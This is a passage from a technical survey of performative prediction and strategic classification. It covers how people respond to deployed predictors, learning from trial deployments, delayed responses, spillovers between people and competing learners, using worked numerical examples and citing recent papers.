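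They also object that the rational model burdens the people being scored. If all applicants can and do add 10 points, the bank's best threshold is 60, since exactly the people who started at 50 or more can reach it. Under mild conditions, no other model in which people never put in more effort than the reward is worth leads to a higher optimal threshold. The rational model therefore also maximizes the average effort qualified people need to be accepted. If applicants don't raise their scores at all, the bank rejects everyone between 50 and 60, most of whom would have repaid.

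### The noisy-response model

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the rule. The errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the true threshold is 60, someone who believes it is 57 stops too early, and someone who believes it is 63 goes further than necessary. These differing errors smooth out the spike and the gap in the population. A locally stable threshold then exists, even if some people do not respond at all. In simulations, the optimal threshold and the burden on qualified people both fell as σ rose.

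The developer now has to estimate σ as well as the cost of moving. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest surveying people about how they perceive the rule, which would let the developer estimate the response without deploying anything. But they also intend σ to cover people's imperfect control over their actions, which such a survey would miss.

Their guarantee for an estimate σ̃ is also weak. With m features, the excess share of wrong decisions is at most

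√(m |σ² − σ̃²| / min(σ², σ̃²))

With one feature and a variance estimate that is 10% too high, the bound is 32 percentage points. Guaranteeing an excess of at most one point would require estimating the variance to within 0.01%. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

If nobody spends more than the reward is worth, the developer can choose an accurate threshold by studying only people who could cross one of the thresholds under consideration, because everyone else gets the same decision however they respond. But this isn't enough to measure the model's influence, since people far below the threshold may still change their behavior in a failed attempt to reach it.

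### Evidence about biased responses

Shared biases do not average out across a population the way random errors do. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, study people who misjudge how much weight a classifier gives to each feature and therefore put too much effort into some features and too little into others. Their user studies support the hypothesis that people respond to algorithms in biased ways. In their theory, these biases can help or harm the firm that uses the classifier.

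In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) build a response model from prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point and overrate small probabilities. They describe two ways that a classifier designed for rational people can fail. It may guard against changes that people never make, as the bank with a threshold of 60 did, or people may change more than its design allows for. They identify loss aversion as a cause of both failures, since it can lead one person to give up and another to overshoot. A developer who knows that people are loss-averse therefore still needs data to tell whether a rational model overestimates or underestimates their response. Lv and colleagues tested their framework on synthetic and real-world datasets, and they take the evidence for the biases from earlier behavioral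 research.

*How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) compares analytical response models with responses generated by large language models, since people may ask language models how to improve their chances. If many applicants took the same advice, their responses could be more alike than if their errors were independent. But a language model's advice is weak evidence of what people do, because they may not follow it.

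### Gaming and improvement

In most of the models so far, people change their features without changing the outcome. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines improvement as the average outcome after people respond to a classifier minus the average outcome without that response. The classifier encourages improvement if this difference is positive and gaming otherwise.

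The main example is a company that favors programmers who contribute to open-source projects. The policy raises skill if contributing makes people better programmers, but if people contribute more only because they are already skilled, extra contributions only raise the score. The company could see the same correlation between contributions and skill in either case.

Checking whether a classifier uses causal features is not enough to tell whether it will improve applicants' skill. Suppose that practice creates skill, but the company scores only an applicant's portfolio, which reflects skill without creating it. If practising makes it easier to build a good portfolio, applicants will do some of both. For instance, let the effort of raising practice by a and the portfolio by b be ½(a² − ab + 1.25b²), and let the applicant's benefit be b. The best response is b = 1 and a = 0.5. If each unit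 of practice adds a unit of skill, the classifier raises skill by 0.5 without measuring practice. Without the −ab term, applicants would work only on their portfolios.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds a similar dependence on costs in a model where people can manipulate their features, improve, or do nothing. When the cost of improvement is high, everyone who acts manipulates. When it is moderate, it is still too high for people far from the threshold, but others choose to improve. Some people who could be sure of acceptance by improving may still risk manipulation because it has a lower cost.

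Miller, Milli and Hardt prove that designing a classifier to encourage improvement is at least as hard as finding the direction of cause and effect between variables. Anyone with a reliable method for designing such classifiers could use it to find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph, given only which variables are connected. Observational data generally cannot reveal those directions. The paper also shows that the same causal knowledge is needed for a common shortcut, which is to assume that actions that raise true quality take more effort or money than those that do not. Experiments can provide that knowledge, so the result does not make designing such classifiers impossible.

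In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) use the published rules as experiments. In one example, an insurer gives a discount to people who have taken a driving course. The course may make people safer, or only careful drivers may sign up. The insurer can find out which by offering different discounts to different groups and comparing their later accidents.

In this model, people choose actions with a quadratic cost, and one action can change several features at once. Buying a new car, for example, raises both the car's safety rating and its replacement cost. The insurer may not see some of the features that affect the outcome. Only a share p of people respond to the rule, so dividing the population's average move by the weight gives pβ, which understates β, the responders' average move per unit of weight.

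Because the outcome is linear in the features and people's moves are linear in the weights, the average improvement is linear in the weights. To find the best rule, the insurer can publish a rule that rewards only the first visible feature to one group, a rule that rewards only the second to another, and so on. With two visible features, if the first rule raises average safety by 0.3 and the second by 0.4, the best rule of length 1 has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and raises safety by 0.5. The insurer doesn't need to know which actions people took or which hidden features changed. But the calculation depends on the cost being quadratic, and a cubic cost would make the improvement nonlinear in the weights.

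These trials measure effects on outcomes, which a model of feature changes leaves out. Without data on accidents, the insurer cannot distinguish a driver who learned from the course from one who only collected the certificate, and an influence penalty on features would apply to both.

Even an insurer that knows the causal effect of training may have to choose between predicting safety accurately and raising it further. Suppose each unit of training raises safety by 0.5, and a weight of w on training leads every driver to take w more units. A weight of 0.5 predicts safety correctly and raises it by 0.25. A weight of 1 raises safety by 0.5 but overstates the effect of training by a factor of two.

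## Learning from trial deployments without a response model

The response models in the last two sections can all be wrong about how people behave, and more data would not correct the mistake. A developer can avoid assuming a response model by deploying slightly different versions of a predictor, measuring the loss of each, and moving towards the versions with lower loss. Researchers call this derivative-free or zeroth-order optimization. It takes many deployments, and it lowers the predictor's loss without estimating the predictor's influence on the data.

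### Estimating a gradient from measured losses

Let A(θ) be the average loss that the developer records after deploying the model with parameters θ. The simplest method repeats four steps.

1. Choose a random direction v of length 1 in the space of the model's d parameters.
2. Deploy the model with parameters θ + hv, where h is the size of the perturbation, and record A(θ + hv).
3. Form the one-point gradient estimate, g = (d/h) A(θ + hv) v.
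4. Subtract a small multiple of g from θ.

Averaging estimates over many random directions can show which direction reduces the loss, though a single loss value cannot. The coin example has one parameter, so v is either 1 or −1. At the stable forecast of 0.625, with h = 0.1, the forecaster publishes either 0.725, with an expected loss of 0.2354, or 0.525, with an expected loss of 0.2454. The two gradient estimates are 2.354 and −2.454, and their average is −0.05, the correct gradient.

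Each estimate is nearly fifty times as large as the gradient, and a smaller perturbation increases this ratio. At h = 0.01 the estimates are about 23.4 and −23.5, because the formula divides nearly the same loss by a smaller number. Even if the forecaster measured every loss perfectly, reaching a standard error of 0.025 would require averaging about 9,200 estimates at h = 0.1 and 880,000 at h = 0.01.

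Hikima and Takeda (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, reduce this noise by subtracting a constant c from the loss before dividing by h. This doesn't change the average estimate, because v is as likely to point one way as the other. With c = 0.2344, the expected loss at the current forecast, the two estimates at h = 0.1 become 0.01 and −0.11. Their bound on the size of the estimate still has two terms that grow like 1/h², one from sampling noise, which more records per deployment would reduce, and one from the gap between c and the current risk. To choose c without further deployments, they average the current model's loss over records from recent deployments, giving more weight to larger samples and to deployments of models similar to the current one.

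The two-point estimate compares deployments on opposite sides of θ:

g = (d/2h) [A(θ + hv) − A(θ − hv)] v

For the coin, this gives −0.05 whichever way v points, apart from sampling noise, which grows as h shrinks. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 takes about 1,900 flips under each forecast at h = 0.1, and about 118,000 at h = 0.01.

In ordinary machine learning, a developer can score both models on the same data, so much of the noise cancels. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, point out that this is impossible when the data react to the deployed model, because each data point comes from a population that was exposed to only one of the models. If the coin ignored forecasts, about 1,500 flips would give the same precision at any h. Liu, Wan and colleagues also give a one-point method that uses the loss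 from the previous deployment as c, so each step needs only one new deployment.

### Comparing a population with itself

A two-point comparison assumes that the first deployment does not affect the data from the second. Suppose the forecaster publishes 0.525 and then 0.725, and people respond the second time to the average of the two forecasts. The coin then lands heads 62.5% of the time in the second deployment instead of 64.5%, and the estimated gradient is −0.005. If the forecaster publishes the forecasts in the opposite order, the estimated gradient is −0.045. The developer must either wait until the first model's effect has worn off, which may take a long time if the population reacts slowly, or show the two models to separate but similar groups that do not affect each other. Only waiting would work for the coin, because a published forecast reaches everyone.

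Conditions must also stay the same between the two deployments. If the coin's starting chance of heads rises by one percentage point after the forecaster has tried 0.525, the estimated gradient moves from −0.05 to about −0.07. With h = 0.01, the same drift would move it to −0.185. Randomizing the order of the two deployments turns this error into noise, which averages out over many comparisons.

*Partially Performative Prediction* bounds the total excess risk in this case, provided the performative risk is convex at every step. Over T steps, the total is at most of order d√T(1 + P), where d is the number of parameters and P is the total distance the optimum moves. With five parameters and a fixed optimum, the bound on the average excess risk falls to 0.1 after about 2,500 steps, ignoring constants. But if the optimum moves steadily, P grows in proportion to T, and the bound no longer guarantees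 that the average excess risk shrinks.

### Ruling out models without deploying them

Gradient estimates based on average losses do not use the individual data points. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses the full sample from each deployment. It starts from the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees the result only for the option it chose. A developer who knows the loss function has more information, because they can also calculate the loss any other model would have had on the same data.

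The other model's performative risk can differ from this calculated loss only because deploying that model would shift the data. If the two models' parameters are a distance Δ apart, the difference is at most LεΔ, where ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map and L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. This gives the developer upper and lower bounds on each undeployed model's risk, so the developer can discard any model whose lower bound exceeds the lowest upper bound.

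For the coin, Lε is 0.2. Suppose the forecaster has published 0.625 often enough that sampling error is negligible. On those flips, a forecast at distance Δ from 0.625 would have had an average loss of 0.2344 + Δ², so its risk if published is at least 0.2344 + Δ² − 0.2Δ. This exceeds 0.2344, the risk of publishing 0.625, whenever Δ is more than 0.2, so one deployment rules out every forecast below 0.425 or above 0.825.

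The full algorithm works in phases. In each phase, it places a grid over the models it has not ruled out, deploys grid models one at a time, and discards any models that the new data rule out. It then halves its error tolerance and repeats the process with a finer grid. It may deploy a model it has already ruled out if the data would help it evaluate nearby models.

The algorithm assumes nothing about the form of the response, but it needs to know Lε in advance, which means having a limit on how strong the performative effect could be. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that ε is generally unknown. A forecaster who assumed 0.02 instead of 0.2 would keep only the forecasts between 0.605 and 0.645, permanently discarding the optimum at 0.667. Assuming 0.4 would be safe, but the first deployment would then rule out only forecasts below 0.225.

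### The price of assuming so little

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the final model's excess risk shrinks like T^(−1/(k+2)) after T deployments, where k is the zooming dimension. This dimension measures how many nearly optimal models there are at each scale and is at most the number of parameters. Lin and Zrnic describe the rate as slightly faster, n^(−1/(d+1)) for n samples. A correct response model with a fixed number of unknowns gives n^(−1/2). The table shows what these rates imply for a model with five parameters, ignoring constants and counting one sample per deployment.

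| Guarantee | Samples for an excess risk of 0.1 | Samples for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response model, n^(−1/2) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Bandit method, as Lin and Zrnic give its rate | 1 million | 10¹² |
| Bandit method, zooming dimension 5 | 10 million | 10¹⁴ |
| Bandit method, zooming dimension 2.5 | 32,000 | 10⁹ |

The last row applies when the risk is bowl-shaped around a single optimum, which halves the zooming dimension. The rates describe the worst case for a strong performative effect. As the effect weakens, exploration needs fewer deployments, and with no effect, one model's data are enough to evaluate every other model.

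The bandit method has no misspecification error, so with enough data it would beat a wrong response model, but that could take a very long time. At the rate Lin and Zrnic give, its excess risk with five parameters is about 0.22 after 10,000 samples. A response model whose misspecification kept its excess risk at 0.1 would still be more accurate at that point.

### Settling for a local optimum

The bandit method needs many trial deployments because it searches for the best model anywhere. Methods that estimate the gradient can use fewer deployments to find a stationary point, where the gradient of the performative risk is close to zero. No small change to the model helps much there, though a very different model might be better. A stationary point need not be performatively stable, because stability requires the first term of the gradient to be zero by itself.

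In 2024, Hikima and Takeda showed that their methods reach a gradient of size τ or less with at most about d^4.5 τ^(−6) samples. They assumed that the loss has bounded variance and that the loss, the population's response and the gradient of the performative risk all change at a limited rate. Hikima and Takeda (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, reduced this to d²τ^(−6) by averaging two-point estimates over many random directions before each step. They needed only the assumptions about the variance and the gradient of the risk. If the second derivatives of the risk also change at a limited rate, the exponent on τ improves to −5, and Liu and colleagues have since improved it to −4.5.

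These sample requirements grow much more slowly with the number of parameters. For 50 parameters and τ = 0.1, d²τ^(−6) is 2.5 billion samples, whereas a rate of n^(−1/51) would require 10⁵¹ samples for an excess risk of 0.1. But a small gradient is a weaker guarantee than a small excess risk. The gradient at the coin's stable point is only −0.05, so a learner using τ = 0.1 could stop there.

A performative risk can also have kinks, such as where a group of people suddenly starts to respond. Liu and colleagues allow for them, requiring only that the risk have a limited slope and the loss a bounded variance. They replace the risk at each point with its average over a ball of radius r, which smooths out the kinks. The two-point estimate of the smoothed risk's gradient is unbiased. They look for a point where some weighted average of the gradients within distance r has length below τ, so the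 bottom of a V-shaped curve qualifies.

Reaching such a point takes about d²r^(−3)τ^(−3) samples. For data that do not react, the best rate they cite is d r^(−1)τ^(−3), which assumes that the loss on each data point has a bounded slope. With five parameters and r = 0.1, the bound for data that react is 500 times larger, again ignoring constants. The guarantee does not cover risks that jump as the parameters change, which could happen if a whole population responded at the same threshold.

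*Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-Order Methods via Exponentially-Shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (Wang, Chakraborty and Shanbhag, 2026) draws the perturbations differently. For convex risks with kinks, the number of updates then grows in proportion to d instead of d². Each update uses more measurements, though, so the total number of measurements is of the same order as before. This saves computation when each update is difficult to calculate, but it doesn't reduce the data that the developer has to collect.

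### Searching over distributions

Sometimes the risk is hard to optimize as a function of the model but easier to optimize as a function of the data it produces. Suppose a seller's average demand is q = e^(−θ) at price θ. Revenue is then θe^(−θ), which peaks at a price of 1 and flattens out at higher prices. At a price of 8 the slope is about −0.002, so noisy measurements would give the seller almost no guidance. As a function of demand, revenue is −q ln q, which is concave everywhere and has a slope of 7 at the same point.

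*Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) takes advantage of such cases by reparameterizing the risk as a function of the distribution's parameters instead of the model's. An outer search perturbs those parameters and moves them towards lower risk. For each distribution the outer search tries, an inner search deploys one model after another until one produces approximately that distribution.

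The method requires the risk to be convex in the distribution's parameters. The developer must also know the form of the distribution, such as a normal distribution with an unknown mean, but not how its parameters depend on the model. Ignoring a factor for the difficulty of comparing distributions, the total excess risk after N samples is of order (d + m)N^(5/6), where m is the number of distribution parameters. With one price and one demand parameter, reaching an average excess risk of 0.1 would take about 64 million samples.

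The inner search provides some information about the performative effect, because it shows which model leads to which data. In principle, a developer who knew the baseline distribution could use the search to look for a model that leaves the data at that baseline. Chen and colleagues use it only to minimize performative risk.

### A lower risk without an estimate of the influence

The forecaster at 0.625 measures a gradient of −0.05, all of which comes from the second term, but the measured losses alone are not enough to identify that source. They show only that slightly higher forecasts have lower losses, so the forecaster moves up to 0.667, exploiting the coin's response without estimating μ. Derivative-free optimization on its own therefore follows the influence incentive, as population-based training did in the tests by Krueger and colleagues.

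The measured losses may not be enough to recover the influence later either. At a forecast of 0.5, heads and tails give the same loss, so the average loss is the same whatever the chance of heads. With more complicated data, many changes in people's behavior can produce the same average loss. The methods of Hikima and Takeda need only the loss values, so a developer could run them without keeping the data that would show what had changed.

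A developer who keeps the data can separate the two terms locally. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* does this by perturbing each parameter in turn, deploying the perturbed model, and scoring the *original* model on the new data. Because the scored model is unchanged, any change in its loss comes from the population's response, apart from sampling noise. In the coin example, publishing 0.725 instead of 0.625 raises the chance of heads to 64.5%. A forecast of 0.625 has a loss of 0.2294 on those flips, compared with 0.2344 on the flips that follow when it is published itself. Dividing the difference by the 0.1 change in the published forecast gives −0.05, the second term.

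The method combines this estimate with the loss on current data to predict the risk of nearby models. It deploys the model with the lowest predicted risk within a set distance of the current one, and reduces that distance if the actual improvement falls too far short of the prediction. In the paper's experiments, methods with a response model could need fewer samples when the response model was accurate, but the trust-region method still worked when a fixed response model fitted poorly.

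The paper uses the second term to lower the risk, but a developer could also measure it to find out how strong the influence incentive is. The term does not measure the effect on people, because it is zero at a forecast of 0.5, where a higher forecast would still make heads more likely. To measure that effect, the forecaster must look at the flips themselves. Raising the forecast by 0.1 raised the chance of heads by two percentage points, which gives a slope of 0.2. Estimating this slope means estimating a performative effect, so all the requirements for doing that apply.

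### Measuring a penalty

A derivative-free method can minimize any objective that the developer can calculate after each deployment, including one with an influence penalty. For example, the forecaster could publish nothing for a while and observe heads 50% of the time. The forecaster could then publish trial forecasts and add a penalty to each one's loss, equal to λ times the squared difference between 50% and the share of heads observed under that forecast. With λ = 10, the search would settle at a forecast of 0.4, as in the earlier comparison of proposals, and the forecaster would not need to fit a response model.

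Sampling error makes the squared difference too large on average. At a forecast of 0.4, the true squared influence is 0.0064. With 100 flips under the forecast and 100 without one, the squared difference averages 0.0113. The forecaster can estimate this excess from the variance of the flips and subtract it.

The penalty is measurable here because it depends on an average and the forecaster can deploy the baseline. A penalty on the squared change in each bank applicant's chance of default is harder to measure, because the bank sees each applicant at only one interest rate. The bank then needs an effect model, and the search will minimize that model's estimate of the penalty, whether or not it is accurate.

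### The people in the trials

Each of these trials exposes people to a model that the developer expects to revise. Smaller perturbations add less loss per trial but require more trials, so the total extra loss falls much less than the loss per trial. At the coin's stable point, perturbing the forecast by 0.1 in either direction adds an average loss of 0.006 per flip, and perturbing it by 0.01 adds 0.00006. Reaching the standard error of 0.025 used earlier takes 3,800 flips with the larger perturbation, for a total extra loss of about 23, and 236,000 flips with the smaller one, for a total of about 14.

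Chen and colleagues argue that evaluating a method should take into account everyone exposed to an imperfect model while the method learns, so they add up the excess loss over every sample. Jagadeesan and colleagues add it up over deployments, and recognize that this measure doesn't favor keeping the current model for longer over deploying a new one. They say that ruling out bad models without trying them benefits the people affected, and they call for limits on what a learner may explore.

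The number of possible models can be a problem even when data are plentiful. A grid with ten values for each of five parameters contains 100,000 models. A bank that deployed a new one every week would need about 1,900 years to try them all. A website could test many models at once on separate groups of users, as long as the groups did not influence one another.

The total excess loss also leaves out harms that the loss function does not measure. If a trial model charges a borrower an interest rate so high that it causes a default, and the model confidently predicted that default, its loss on that borrower is low. The trial then counts as a success, even though the borrower would have repaid at a lower rate.

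## Responses that are delayed or spread between people

Most of the methods described so far assume that a deployment has its full effect immediately, and many also assume that people respond only to the outputs they receive themselves. But a borrower may take months to change how they use credit, and drivers who follow an app affect other drivers. When either assumption fails, even a large, well-randomized trial can measure the wrong effect.

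### A trial that ends too soon

A response is stateful if the next data distribution depends on the current one as well as on the deployed model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, write this as

d′ = Tr(d; θ)

where d is the current distribution, d′ is the next one, and Tr is a fixed rule that the developer does not know. If the developer keeps deploying the same θ, the data may settle on a long-run distribution, which takes over the role of D(θ). Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this fits the template of a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, with the current distribution as the state and the choice of model as the action.

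In the simplest case, each period closes a fixed share of the gap between the current data and the long-run data. Suppose the forecaster has published nothing for a long time and then starts publishing 0.625. The chance of heads will eventually rise from 50% to 62.5%, but each period closes only 10% of the remaining gap. After ten periods, 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the gap is still open, and the chance of heads is 58.1%. Measuring the effect at the end of a ten-period trial gives 8.1 percentage points, which is 65% of the final effect. Pooling the flips from all ten periods gives only 41% of the final effect.

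If the forecaster waits until the coin has settled at 62.5% and then subtracts the 8.1 points, the counterfactual target is 54.4% instead of 50%, so it still contains 35% of the influence. A penalty on the squared influence would be only 42% of the correct size. More flips per period would reduce the noise in these estimates but would not correct them.

A forecaster who knows the speed of the response can correct the estimate by dividing it by 0.65, but the correction is sensitive to the assumed speed. Assuming that each period closes 20% of the gap gives a final effect of 9.1 points, while assuming 5% gives 20.3.

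The forecaster could estimate the speed by measuring the effect twice. The chance of heads rises by 5.1 points in the first five periods and by 3.0 in the next five, and the forecaster can use the ratio of these increases to calculate how fast the response is slowing. With 10,000 flips at each measurement, the later measurement has a standard error of about half a point. An error of that size would change the estimated final effect from 12.5 points to about 10 or 16.

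### Delays of other shapes

This calculation also relies on the gap closing by the same share each period. Brown and colleagues describe another possibility, in which several groups learn about the model at different speeds. The first group responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. With ten equal groups, the early data look almost the same as before:

| Periods since deployment | Share of final effect if 10% of the gap closes each period | Share of final effect with ten groups |
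|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 100% |
| 22 | 90% | 100% |

With ten groups, an early estimate covers only the people who found out about the model first, so a correction based on it would ignore the model's influence on everyone else.

Some responses speed up before they slow down. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the population is a mixture of groups whose shares change with the model's accuracy on each group. Suppose a model is right about 90% of the time for one group and 80% for another, and each group grows in proportion to the model's accuracy on it. If the first group starts at 10% of users, it makes up 27% after ten periods and 54% after twenty. Its share rises more in the second ten periods than in the first, even though no individual user has changed.

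Delay can also make a response stronger than it looks. Brown and colleagues give an example in which retraining fails for this reason. The data are a single number d, the loss is the squared error, and the next value of d is 1 + εd + εθ. At ε = 0.6, raising θ by one unit raises the next value by 0.6, but part of each increase carries over, so if θ stays fixed the total effect builds up to 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. Because this is more than one, each round of retraining moves the model further than the last. Retraining converges only if ε is below one half, whereas without the carry-over it would converge for any ε below one.

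### Waiting for the response to settle

The obvious remedy is to keep each model in place for longer. In *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (2022), Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues analyze this approach for responses that close a fixed share of the gap each period. The share that remains open after each period, r, is 0.9 for the coin. Their algorithms repeatedly deploy a model for several periods, then update it using only the data from the end of that time.

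One version needs only measured losses, as in the previous section. The other also uses a known response matrix, so it needs fewer updates. Both need r, because it determines how long to wait. At r = 0.9, closing 90% of the gap takes 22 periods, and closing 99% takes 44. If the performative risk is strongly convex, waiting increases the total number of periods by only a logarithmic factor.

Ray and colleagues tested the algorithms on a simulation built from SFpark, a San Francisco pilot that adjusted parking prices about every eight weeks to keep 60–80% of spaces occupied. On one block of Beach Street, the price rose from $3 to $4.25 an hour and occupancy fell from about 61% to 41%, so they estimated that each extra dollar lowers occupancy by about 16 percentage points. In the simulation, both algorithms came close to the 70% occupancy target on that block, at lower prices than the city had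 charged. These results do not show that the estimates were right, because the simulated drivers responded to prices as estimated.

There is some reason to doubt them. For that block, Ray and colleagues estimated r = 0.959 per week, which means that 28% of the final effect would appear within eight weeks and 90% would take about 55 weeks. On the other blocks they report, r ranges from 0.793 to 0.996, so the share that appears within eight weeks could be anywhere from 84% to 3%. Yet they describe eight weeks as long enough for drivers to settle, and their method of estimating r assumes that occupancy had settled by the week before each price change. If it had, the true r must be well below 0.959. If r is 0.959, the estimated effect of price is probably too small, because it relies on occupancy in the final week of the last price.

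### Estimating the speed along with the effect

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, avoid waiting by calculating where the data will settle. Their method, stateful performative gradient descent, extends the performative gradient descent described earlier. It compares recent deployments to estimate two slopes. The first, a, is the change in the next period's data per unit of change in the model, with the current data held fixed. The second, b, is the change in the next period's data per unit of change in the current data, with the model held fixed. The long-run effect of changing the model is then

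a + ab + ab² + … = a/(1 − b)

For the slow coin, a is 0.02 and b is 0.9, which gives 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, the correct value of μ. The forecaster does not need to know the speed of the response in advance, because b measures it. When the response is slow, however, a small error in b causes a large error in the estimated long-run effect. Estimating b as 0.95 instead of 0.9 would double the estimate to 0.4.

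The method also requires that the developer know the form of the data distribution and that the data settle on the same long-run distribution wherever they start. If the model and the distribution each have d parameters, the method compares at least 2d past deployments. It adds small random changes to each model so that the deployments differ enough for the comparison to work.

In the 2021 simulations, Izzo and colleagues varied how long it took for 99% of the previous model's effect to fade. Even when this took 64 deployments, their method came close to the optimum within 50, while methods that had to wait for the effect to fade did worse as the delay grew. In another simulation, spammers were penalized both for departing from their original message and for changing the current version, so they adapted gradually. The method found the best spam filter in six deployments.

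The long-run slope is also what a developer needs to estimate a deployed model's influence, at least for small changes.

### Learning from unsettled data

Holding a model in place and using only the last data collected discards all the earlier data. Liu, Li and Wai (2024) also use the earlier data in *Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data*. They treat the data as a Markov chain, in which each new data point depends on the previous one and on the deployed model.

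1. Pick a random direction and keep it for several periods.
2. In each period, deploy the current model with a small perturbation in that direction, and form a one-point gradient estimate from the measured loss.
3. Update the model immediately, but give less weight to the early periods, when the data are furthest from settled.
4. Pick a new direction, reduce the perturbation and the size of the updates, and repeat.

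A "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1 sets the weights. At 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one after it. At 0, only the last period counts, which is equivalent to waiting. The "two timescales" are the rates at which the updates and the perturbation shrink. The updates shrink faster because smaller perturbations make the gradient estimates noisier.

The developer needs an upper limit on how slowly past effects fade, because it determines how long to keep each direction. With a limit of 0.9 per period, the developer keeps the thousandth direction for about 131 periods. This falls to about 20 with a limit of 0.5, provided the forgetting factor is no larger than 0.5. Reaching a gradient of size τ takes about d²τ^(−6) samples, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Hikima and Takeda's rate for data that respond immediately is the same, though a slow response makes the logarithmic factor larger.

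In a simulation with five prices where 10% of the gap closed each period, the method earned more than two alternatives that ignored the delay. In a regression task where 25% closed each period, Liu and colleagues also tried the two-stage method of Miller and colleagues, which missed the optimum even with 10,000 records for fitting the response.

A likely reason is that the two-stage method draws a new random model for each record. Earlier models are then uncorrelated with the current one, so least squares estimates only the immediate part of the response. If a population closes 10% of the gap to its long-run response each period, the fitted effect would converge to a tenth of the true long-run effect, and collecting more records would not correct the error.

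Liu and colleagues' method never estimates how people respond to the model. They see this as an advantage, partly because data on people's reactions may be sensitive, but a developer who wants to measure the model's influence needs such data.

### When one person's output affects another

A spillover occurs when the model's output for one person changes another person's outcome. Most trials compare people who received different outputs, and spillovers can make the estimate from this comparison far from the effect of deploying the model to everyone.

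Suppose a town has a main road that takes 10 minutes and a side road that takes 20, plus 0.3 minutes on either road for each percent of drivers using it. Without an app, everyone takes the main road, and the trip takes 40 minutes. In a trial, an app sends a random 10% of drivers to the side road. They arrive in 23 minutes while everyone else takes 37, so the app seems to save 14 minutes. But if the app sends everyone to the side road, the trip takes 50 minutes, ten more than with no app. The trial's estimate has the wrong sign, and the app also affected the comparison group by making its trip three minutes shorter.

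Spillovers can also make a model seem to change a total when it only changes how that total is divided. Suppose 100 people apply for 50 jobs and a model recommends 50 of the applicants. If 70% of the recommended applicants and 30% of the others get jobs, the hiring rates differ by 40 percentage points, but 50 people would have been hired without the model too.

The function M(x, ŷ) from the section on logged data cannot describe either case, because it makes a person's outcome depend only on the prediction made for that person. A developer would need to model how the outcome also depends on the predictions made for other people, for example through the share of drivers sent to each road.

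The parking data may contain spillovers of this kind. Ray and colleagues estimated each block's response from its own price, which leaves out drivers who respond to a higher price by parking around the corner. On one block of Hawthorne Street, the estimate implies that each extra dollar *raised* occupancy by about 45 percentage points. Drivers avoiding more expensive blocks nearby could produce that result, but so could other changes in the area during the same period.

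One solution is to compare whole towns instead of individual drivers, and to vary the share of drivers in each town who receive the app's advice. This works if few drivers cross between towns, but a trial with 20 towns has only 20 independent units. If drivers also responded as slowly as the coin, and each period lasted a week, the trial would need to run for five months to show 90% of the effect.

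### Several learners and one population

Other developers' models may be changing the same data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of several navigation apps whose advice jointly determines commute times. Zhang and colleagues describe a bank that tightens its approval rule and so sends more applicants to its competitors. The competitors' data then change even though their own models have not.

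Suppose that two forecasters publish forecasts θ₁ and θ₂ for the same coin, and the chance of heads is 0.5 + 0.1θ₁ + 0.1θ₂. Both retrain on the same flips, so their forecasts are always equal. Each forecaster's log is then indistinguishable from that of a single forecaster with μ = 0.2, and each will conclude that its own forecast has twice its true effect. At the stable point of 0.625, each estimates that it has raised the chance of heads by 12.5 percentage points, which is actually the combined effect of both. If one of them uses 50% as its counterfactual target, the target is too low, because heads would come up 56.25% of the time if that forecaster published nothing and the other still published 0.625.

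The error can go the other way. If the second forecaster lowered its forecast by the same amount whenever the first raised its own, the first would measure no effect.

Zhang and colleagues extend plug-in optimization to this setting, but fitting the response then requires a record of every learner's models, which competing banks are unlikely to share. Their analysis of retraining also requires weaker responses than the analysis for one learner does. The squares of the learners' ratios εβ/γ must add up to less than one, so four banks with equal ratios would each need a ratio below one half, while a single bank would need a ratio below one.

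Stability alone requires much less. Farina and Perdomo consider "no-regret" learners, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, whatever data arrive. Such a learner can retrain on its entire history and then pick at random from the models it has deployed. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture approaches stability with no assumption about how people respond, and they extend the result to several learners and to responses that depend on past models. For a single forecaster with squared error, their bound implies that after 1,000 flips the mixture's expected loss is at most 0.008 higher than any fixed forecast's would have been on the same data. The method does not require information about how fast the population responds or what rival learners are doing, but it also does not estimate how much of the outcome each learner caused.

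The first forecaster can estimate its own effect by varying its forecast at random. If the second forecaster's forecast stays the same during the trial, the estimated slope is 0.1. In a longer trial, the second forecaster will retrain on flips that the first has influenced. Once the second forecaster has settled, each unit of change in the first forecast moves the chance of heads by 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, because the second forecast now moves too. Both estimates are correct, but only the larger one includes the second forecaster's response. A developer who wants to penalize the first forecaster's influence has to decide whether to count that response.

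## Measured effects in deployed systems

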